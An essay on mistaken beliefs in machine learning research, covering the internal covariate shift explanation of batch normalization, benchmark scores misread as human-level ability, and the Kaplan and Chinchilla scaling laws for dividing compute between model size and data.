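People who used batch normalization lost little by believing the wrong explanation. *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on a talk by Ioffe, reports that the method and the higher learning rates it allowed cut Inception's training time from a month to three days. Ioffe gave the talk, "Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", in July 2025, when the machine learning conference ICML honoured the 2015 paper for its lasting influence. The wrong explanation had also led Ioffe and Szegedy to the method.

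The belief mainly hurt researchers who tried to improve training by reducing the shift. *Normalization Propagation* tried this, though it also addressed a real weakness of batch normalization, which doesn't work with batches of one. As late as 2023, Stoica and Simionescu were testing another way to solve the supposed problem, according to *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025). Nobody seems to have estimated how much such work there was, or examined whether the belief delayed the search for networks without normalization.

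The original explanation, that batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift, also still appears in teaching materials. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says this "seems not to be a valid explanation", but adds that it deserves no more criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims published every year. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) presents reduced shift and a smoother loss surface as complementary explanations, and considers the second easier to test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes later layers as chasing a moving target, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) tells students that normalization resolves internal covariate shift. A student who learns this would have no reason to expect tanh to work as a replacement for normalization.

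## Benchmark scores taken as human-level ability, 2015–2021

Between 2015 and 2021, models passed the published human scores on well-known tests of image recognition, reading and language understanding. The scores were mostly correct, but people wrongly took them as evidence of human-level ability.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (error with five guesses) | February 2015 | 4.94% | 5.1% |
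| SQuAD (answers matching exactly) | January 2018 | 82.65% | 82.30% |
| GLUE (average score) | July 2019 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE (average score) | January 2021 | 90.3 | 89.8 |

SQuAD has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks, and SuperGLUE is its harder successor. Microsoft built the winning models for ImageNet, SQuAD and SuperGLUE. Alibaba was just behind on SQuAD, at 82.44%. The winning GLUE model, XLNet, came from Carnegie Mellon University and Google.

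Calling such a model human-level combines two claims. The first is that the score is real, meaning the model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind. The second is that the score shows an ability, such as reading, without which a model could not do this well. A pupil who notices that the longest option in a teacher's multiple-choice tests is usually correct will do well on that teacher's next test too, so the marks are real, but they don't show any knowledge of the subject. A benchmark score is also a proxy, and a model can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

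The experiments that tested these claims used models of that period, so their results are no guide to what current models can do.

### One person and 1,500 photographs

The ImageNet result comes from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which took the human error rate of 5.1% from the contest organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That rate came from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, choosing five labels for each from a list of 1,000 categories. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 test images and got 12.0% wrong.

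The model's lead of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three images out of 1,500. With a sample that size, the human error rate has a sampling error of about 1.1 points either way, so the comparison could not show whether the model was better than even that one person.

The human annotator and the models also made different mistakes, so similar error rates didn't mean similar visual abilities. About 37% of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar kinds of animal, such as the more than 120 dog breeds on the list, and another 24% came from not knowing that the right category was an option. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, made about a fifth of its errors on small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, while the annotator made no errors of that kind.

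Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. But they subtitled their paper "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", and that claim spread more widely than the warning. The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* still compares models with a trained human's error of about 5% and mentions "super-human" performance. It credits a later network, with an error of 3.57%, as the first to beat people.

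### Human scores on the language tests

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected several workers' answers to each question in *SQuAD*, treated one as the human attempt, and marked it against the others. On the strictest measure, an answer counts only if it matches another exactly. If the attempt is "Broncos" and the other workers selected "Denver Broncos", it is marked wrong, although everyone understood the paragraph. The human score of 82.3% therefore depends partly on how consistently workers chose where an answer should start and end. A model can learn where answers usually start and end from tens of thousands of training examples.

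The other measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the given answer that also appear in the accepted answer, and recall is the share of words in the accepted answer that also appear in the given one. For "Broncos", precision is 1 and recall is ½, so F1 is 0.67. People scored an F1 of 91.2%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), no model beat that until September 2018, so the announcements of January 2018 were true only for exact matches.

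Estimates of the human F1 score on SQuAD varied. Rajpurkar and colleagues first reported 86.8%, and the later figure was 91.2%. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different method and got 80.7%. A model that scored 85% would have been about four points above the lowest estimate and six below the highest.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) made a deliberately conservative estimate of human performance on GLUE. They gave non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples of each task, and the resulting score was 87.1. The best model at the time had 83.9, and XLNet passed the human score within about two months. The models had trained on far more examples than the people saw, nearly 400,000 for one of the tasks.

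To measure human performance, *SuperGLUE* (2019) gave its workers some training and took the majority vote of five. But Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues pointed out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that most of the human scores came from only 100 questions per task. On a task of yes-or-no questions, for example, those 100 made up 3% of the test set. People scored 89.0% and the best of the five leading models scored 92.4%. The human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the model's lead could be due to chance.

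Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. In one reading task, a question about what changes an object's motion had "Mass of the object" marked true and "The object's mass" marked false. Nobody could get both right by understanding the text, though a model might pick up a pattern in how the workers had marked such answers. The models had their largest lead over people, 7.8 points, on this task.

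Pay may have mattered too. It ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and poorly paid workers had little reason to be careful. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but also that nobody could claim people were still better without fairer tests.

### Distracting sentences

Better human scores would have made the comparisons fairer but would not have shown whether the models could read. Jia and Liang (2017) had tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* six months before the SQuAD announcements. They gave each paragraph an extra final sentence that looked relevant to the question but did not answer it.

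One of the paragraphs, about the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl, said that John Elway had led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the model correctly answered "John Elway".

To make a distracting sentence, a program first changes names and numbers in the question. Here it changed 38 to 37 and Super Bowl XXXIII to Champ Bowl XXXIV. It then picks a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case another person's name, and combines it with the altered question to form a statement. Finally, paid workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model then answered "Jeff Dean", although the sentence was about a different game and gave nobody's age.

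Jia and Liang tested 16 published models with distracting sentences added to the passage, and the models' average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but mostly because the test tried up to five distracting sentences per question and kept the worst answer, so a careless slip on any of the five counted against them. With a single sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models still lost about 29 on average.

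The reading models treated a sentence about a different man and a different game as if it answered the question, because it shared words with the question. This was almost the opposite of the failure that adversarial examples caused in image classifiers, which changed their answers when nothing that mattered to a person had changed.

### Answering without the premise

Other researchers found that some language tests contained clues to their answers. The task in natural language inference is to determine from one sentence, the premise, whether another, the hypothesis, must be true, must be false or could be either. To create SNLI, a large benchmark for this task, researchers showed workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

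In one premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks was talking to two men on a loading dock. For the false hypothesis, a worker wrote that she was not taking money for any of the sticks, and for the uncertain one, that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Many workers likewise added a negation to make a sentence false or a purpose to make it uncertain, and a model could learn to detect these patterns.

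Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a more varied benchmark included in GLUE, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

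They then split the SNLI test questions into those the simple classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, compared with 86.5% overall. Even a perfect reader would show some of this gap, because questions with wrong or doubtful labels are more likely to end up in the second group. The overall score had exaggerated the model's ability to draw inferences, but 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model must have been using the premise as well.

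By 2017, researchers had also shown that models could choose the right ending for a story without reading the story, and that models answering questions about pictures relied on similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could do well without the premise even when language models, rather than people, had written the inference questions.

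### Removing the clues

If a model relies on such clues, removing them should lower its score. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested this on BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. BERT had to choose which of two assumptions makes an argument work. Before the clues were removed, its best run scored 77%, while untrained people averaged about 80%.

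In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two assumptions to choose from are that other search engines do not redirect to Google and that all of them do. The first supports the claim, but a model could also get this right by picking the option that contains "not". Only one option contained "not" in 64% of the questions, and in those questions that option was correct 61% of the time.

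Niven and Kao first hid the claim and the reason from BERT, leaving it only the two assumptions, and it still scored up to 71%. They then added a copy of every test question with the claim reversed. When the claim is reversed to say that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. A rule based only on the assumptions picks the same one both times, so it is right once in each pair and scores 50%. BERT averaged 50.4% on this version, and its best run reached 53.3%.

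Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That conclusion is fair for this task, though BERT had only 1,210 training examples. Its near-human score of 77% was the best of 20 runs, and the median was only 71%.

### Cases where shortcuts fail

These are examples of shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on the benchmark's questions but not on the task in general. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed which shortcuts inference models were likely to learn and built a test set, HANS, in which those shortcuts give the wrong answer half the time. The simplest shortcut is to assume that a hypothesis is true if all its words are in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one when the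 premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. They then used the HANS test set to check whether the models relied on a shortcut, which was to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. All four models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every example that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer called the judge".

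People recruited online averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%, so some of the sentences were tricky. But the online group did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so their mistakes did not come from the shortcut.

The training data explain much of the failure. MultiNLI had 2,158 examples that fit the shared-words shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. Every model trained on it learned from the same imbalanced data, so good results from several models on its test set were not independent evidence that they could draw inferences.

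McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. This suggests that the models could have learned the right rule all along, but that the original training data did little to favor it. BERT still failed on some kinds of sentence that the new examples left out. Its score on the ordinary MultiNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the benchmark could not distinguish a model that used the shortcut from one that had largely stopped using it.

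By 2019, the belief that high scores on these benchmarks showed human-level reading or inference had lost its support. The best evidence against it covered SQuAD, the inference benchmarks and the argument task. Nobody had tested every task in GLUE and SuperGLUE as thoroughly.

### A new test set for ImageNet

Many researchers doubted that ImageNet scores would hold up on new images. Research groups had compared their models on the same images for years and kept whatever scored best, which could have tuned the models to those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) extended their earlier study of CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the website ImageNet had used, choosing photographs from about the same years and giving workers the same instructions.

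"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on new images collected by closely following the original benchmark's procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% when only its first guess counted. With five guesses, its error rose from about 4% to 10%, above the estimated human error rate of 5.1% that it had seemed to beat.

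But the models stayed in almost the same order, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 60% on the old images would score 46.4% on the new ones, a loss of 13.6 points, while one that scored 80% would score 68.6%, a loss of 11.4 points. As on CIFAR-10, the better models lost less. If the drop came from tuning to the old images, one would expect them to lose more.

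This result counted against the pessimists' belief that reusing the test set had made the benchmark scores unreliable. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, but even then the progress from one model to the next would be real.

### Why the new photographs were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They could measure this because they had shown each photograph to at least ten workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They had chosen the new images to match the old ones on this measure. When they instead used the photographs that workers had selected most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set.

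*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching and explained it with two piles of coins, one fair and one rigged to always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

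Most of the poor pictures had already been removed from ImageNet, but not from the pool of candidates for the new test set. If an old and a new photograph each get seven votes out of ten, the new one is more likely to be a poor picture that received that many votes by chance. Matching the votes therefore makes the new set harder than the old one, even though their vote counts are the same.

Recht's group had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers and measured 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise as the labelled object. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. A simpler statistical correction left 5.7 points. By either estimate, most of the drop came from how the new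 set was collected, which made the original scores look more trustworthy.

The models were still more sensitive than people to these small differences between photographs. Recht and colleagues had tested people only on CIFAR-10, where they did about as well on the new images as on the old. In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested five people on ImageNet after they had spent a long time learning its categories. All the models did worse on the new photographs, but the people did equally well on both sets. Only the latest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people, so by that standard the 2015 announcement of human-level image recognition was about five years early.

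## How to divide compute between model size and data, 2020–2026

Anyone who trains a language model has to decide how large to make it and how much text to train it on. Between 2020 and 2022, the developers of the largest models put most of their extra compute into size. This choice was supported by a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. The law gave the wrong split between size and data, so their models were several times too large for the compute used to train them.

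A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and backpropagation takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes a compute of about

C ≈ 6ND

With 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, for example, a developer could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't absorb everything in the text and one that is too large is trained on too little text for its size.

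### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for the best model size by training transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The best number of parameters, N, grew with compute, C, as C^0.73. Since C = 6ND, the number of training tokens, D, grew only as C^0.27.

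Large models also needed fewer tokens than small ones to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues, who wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", therefore advised training very large models and stopping while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

Two years later, a group at DeepMind got a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that parameters and tokens should both grow as about C^0.5. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model DeepMind built to test it. The two laws lead to very different plans for spending a larger budget:

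| Increase in compute | Parameters (2020 law) | Tokens (2020 law) | Parameters and tokens (Chinchilla law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Hoffmann and colleagues quote slightly different multiples for the 2020 law in the first row, 5.5 and 1.8. Under that law, tokens per parameter fall to about a third with every tenfold increase in compute, while under the Chinchilla law they stay the same.

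### Three hundred billion tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and other developers then used about the same amount of text for models up to three times its size. The table gives compute as 6ND, in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Petaflop-days |
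|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,600 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,700 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5,800 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 9,900 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 6,800 |

These developers did not follow the 2020 law exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, the law's best model would have had about 520 billion parameters and been trained on 100 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was much smaller than the law implied. From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, compute grew by a factor of 2.7. The law implied that parameters should double and tokens should rise by about 30%, but parameters tripled and tokens fell by 10%.

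Hoffmann and colleagues trace the use of 300 billion training tokens both to the 2020 scaling law and to GPT-3's training set-up. The law gave developers a reason to concentrate on model size, and they could copy the token count from GPT-3. Because nearly everyone used that number, comparing these models could show that larger ones did better, but not whether more text would have been better still.

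### How Chinchilla beat Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponents in three ways. First they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50. Then they fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one. On a graph of loss against size, every budget produced a valley, and the lowest points of the valleys gave an exponent of 0.49. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

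L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

The best division of compute follows from this formula. At a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The change lowers the second term by α% and raises the third by β%. At the best size, the gain and the loss cancel:

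α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. The original fit gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, but it contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected it and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, the formula shows what was wrong with Gopher:

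| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.031, but its shortage of text raised it by 0.057. Because loss falls so slowly as compute grows, even the net difference of 0.026 represents a lot of computing. By this formula, a model with the best proportions could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

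DeepMind tested the prediction by building Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training tokens. The two models used the same training compute by DeepMind's own count, which is more exact than 6ND. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run, since that depends on the number of parameters.

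The comparison was imperfect because Hoffmann and colleagues had also switched to a better optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the parameters, and slightly altered how the model splits text into tokens. They also warned that four times as much training text could contain more of the test passages, so they gave less weight to scores on predicting text. But a separate comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs also favoured their choice of size over the 2020 law's. Together with the 400 smaller runs, these results overturned the belief that extra compute should go mostly into size.

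### What the 2020 paper had already reported

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own laws contradicted each other. They had fitted one law for the lowest loss at a given compute, and another for the lowest loss from a given amount of data, however large the model. With C in petaflop-days, these were

lowest loss for the compute = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050

lowest loss for the data = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

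Their division of compute supplied about 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 tokens. Putting that number into the second law gives these results:

| Petaflop-days | Tokens | Lowest loss for the compute | Lowest loss for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, a model would have to reach a loss of 1.33 with an amount of text for which the lowest possible loss is 1.49. At least one of the laws had to fail before that point. In a section on this problem, Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point near 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that it might be where transformers had extracted all the reliable information in text.

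They also described this point as many orders of magnitude away. But training GPT-3, released later that year by OpenAI, took about 3,600 petaflop-days, and training Gopher took 6,700 by DeepMind's count. Both were well inside the uncertainty range of the predicted breakdown. The largest model used to derive the 2020 law had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

In hindsight, the contradiction could have been resolved more simply by assuming that the number of tokens grows as C^0.5. The lowest loss the data allows would then fall as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the C^−0.050 of the other law, and the two would not cross at any budget a developer could reach. But the exponent of 0.73 came from measurements that fitted a straight line well, so a reader in 2020 had good reason to doubt the extrapolation before the exponent.

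In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues had found that the amount of data should grow faster than model size, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that it could grow more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues noted this conflict in their 2020 paper but did not explain it. The Chinchilla law, under which data and model size grow equally, falls between the two results. The comparison in the 2020 paper seems to have been about how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which is not quite the same question as how to divide a fixed compute budget. The conflict was a reason to check the 2020 law but did not refute it.

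### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, which reduces the loss towards the end. The 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every run. When researchers measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so short training looked less effective than it could have been. This explanation was plausible, but their Chinchilla paper showed only that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the exponent.

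Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation by copying the 2020 set-up and correcting it step by step. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then extrapolated each result to Chinchilla's budget. These are their results on one of two collections of web text:

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
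|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88. They got 0.73 by calculating how their models would have performed with smaller batches.

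The 2020 study left out of its compute the last layer of a language model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. These make up most of a small model. A transformer with 2 layers, each 128 units wide, has 0.4 million parameters by the 2020 count, but a table for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens adds another 6.4 million. In a transformer with 48 layers of 1,600 units, the table adds only 80 million to 1,475 million. The larger network is therefore 3,750 times as big as the smaller one by the 2020 count, but only 228 times as big with the table included.

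If the Chinchilla law is right, the larger network should get 228 times as many tokens. By the 2020 count, size would then grow 3,750 times while compute grew 3,750 × 228, or 855,000 times. Those figures imply an exponent of about 0.60, even though the true exponent under that law is 0.5.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. The 2020 experiments gave every model a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, this was about as many tokens as a model should have had in total, or more, so small models had to train for too long to finish warmup. This made the best number of tokens look too high at small budgets. As budgets increased, it therefore seemed to grow too slowly, and the best model size seemed to grow too fast. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

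The Chinchilla paper had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but this correction moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The final set-up had no decay and still reproduced the Chinchilla law. These results refuted the paper's explanation of the disagreement but confirmed its law. Decay still lowers the loss, but researchers don't need it to find out how to divide compute.

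The last correction dealt mainly with batch size. The 2020 experiments used batches of about 524,000 tokens, so small models trained for only a few hundred steps at small compute budgets. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. On their second dataset, the same series of corrections ended at an exponent of 0.518.

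How much each correction contributes depends on the order in which they are applied, so the table's breakdown is not fixed. The published exponent of 0.73 already included an adjustment for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old parameter count and the long warmup, they got 0.717, so those two choices are enough to explain the published law.

The evidence comes from small models, and Chinchilla's compute budget is about 23,000 times the largest budget tested. The predicted model size for Chinchilla's budget, 77 billion parameters, is still close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion. The final experiment and the tuning together used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.06% of Gopher's compute, so finding the error didn't require a training run on Gopher's scale. In 2020, however, nobody knew which choices to test.

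Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They started from the Chinchilla formula, removed embeddings from the parameter count and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla fit and 0.78 with the corrected one. They also trained five tiny models, with up to 4.6 million parameters, and measured an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. Switching from the 2020 learning-rate decay schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. If decay had caused the disagreement, the exponent should have fallen.

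The two explanations differ on how much the parameter count matters. Pearce and Song got close to 0.73 from the parameter count and the small size of the models alone, while Porian and colleagues also needed the long warmup. Porian's group used about a thousand times as much compute and tuned its models more carefully, so its account is probably more complete. But both groups found that the parameter count was the largest single cause.

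### Mistakes in the Chinchilla analysis

At Gopher's compute budget, the Chinchilla paper's first method gave a best model size of 67 billion parameters, but its fitted formula gave 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight curve in the data and to the way their fit gave less weight to the smaller runs.

Besiroglu and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, found that the cause was a mistake in the fitting. They recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original fit had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit gave about 20, in line with the other two methods.

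The Chinchilla team confirmed that their program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting routine stopped before it had found the best values. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The paper's uncertainty range for one exponent, only 0.454 to 0.455, was another sign of error. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

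The error went uncorrected for two years in one of the field's best-known papers. It had little effect on the main advice, because two other methods supported that advice and DeepMind had chosen a model size near the top of its estimated range. It had a greater effect on other calculations that used the published formula.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives for the network designs listed beside them. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. Deliberately multiplying every count by the same number left the ratio constant across compute budgets, but adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute. This helps to explain why leaving out the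 embeddings skewed the 2020 results so much, since it removed a large share of the parameters in small models and almost none in large ones. The check used the same 240 recovered results, so it shows that the conclusion survives counting errors but adds no new experimental evidence.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also criticize the formula itself. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, they argue that it has no theoretical basis and fits the Chinchilla results poorly. When they predicted the loss with a small neural network instead, the average squared error on held-out results fell by almost half. They also found that β varied with model size, mostly between about 0.3 and 0.6, although the formula treats it as a constant. Yet a formula that fits the loss poorly overall can still give nearly the right split between model size and data. Their method gave exponents of 0.482 for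 parameters and 0.504 for tokens, against 0.513 and 0.487 from the formula.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) described a flaw in the method of fixed budgets, which many developers had adopted because it is simple. The method fits a parabola to each valley, but real valleys are lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true one even with perfect data. The range of model sizes tested can make this error worse. Meta used the method to plan Llama 3 405B, which had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's results from a graph and estimated that the method had overstated the best number of tokens by about 60%. The mistake wasted 6.5% of the compute, worth roughly $1.4 million (with a plausible range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million). By comparison, about half of Gopher's compute was wasted.

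The evidence for 20 tokens per parameter is weaker than the evidence that model size and data should grow together. Researchers at DeepSeek found that cleaner text favoured larger models and fewer tokens. On one dataset they measured an exponent of 0.578 for parameters. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's models had seen some of the text more than once. Another group found that its models did best with more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla had. Developers should therefore treat 20 as a measurement for one kind of model and text, and repeat the measurement for their own.

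### Training past 20 tokens per parameter

Developers now deliberately train many small and medium-sized models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is consistent with the Chinchilla law rather than a second reversal, because the law only predicts which model has the lowest loss for a given training budget. Developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards, which takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes.

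Suppose a company wants a model as good as Chinchilla but with half the parameters, 35 billion instead of 70 billion. In the corrected formula, the loss from limited size rises from 0.081 to 0.104, so the loss from limited data has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053. That requires about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training then takes about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, 30% more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³.

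The smaller model saves 70 billion operations on every token, so it makes up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. If 100 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, that would take 25 days. From then on the company saves money, and the model also fits on cheaper hardware. The more use a developer expects, the smaller the model should be and the longer it should train. But a model that is too small can't reach the same loss, however much text it trains on.

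Kaplan and colleagues wrote in an appendix that a smaller model is useful when running costs matter, and Hoffmann and colleagues listed low running costs among Chinchilla's advantages. Developers who train past 20 tokens per parameter still need the same kind of scaling law to calculate how much extra training a smaller model requires. According to Czech and colleagues, developers still often train the largest models near the best ratio for training compute alone, because each percentage point of wasted compute costs the most money there.

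Showing that a different division gives a lower loss for the same training compute would refute the law. Some preliminary evidence suggests that the best division depends on the training method. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers using a scheme that adjusts starting weights and learning rates to the width of the network. The best number of parameters grew with training compute C as about C^0.42 and the best number of tokens as C^0.58, so the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with compute. Their networks had only two or four layers, and they say the result needs testing at larger scales.

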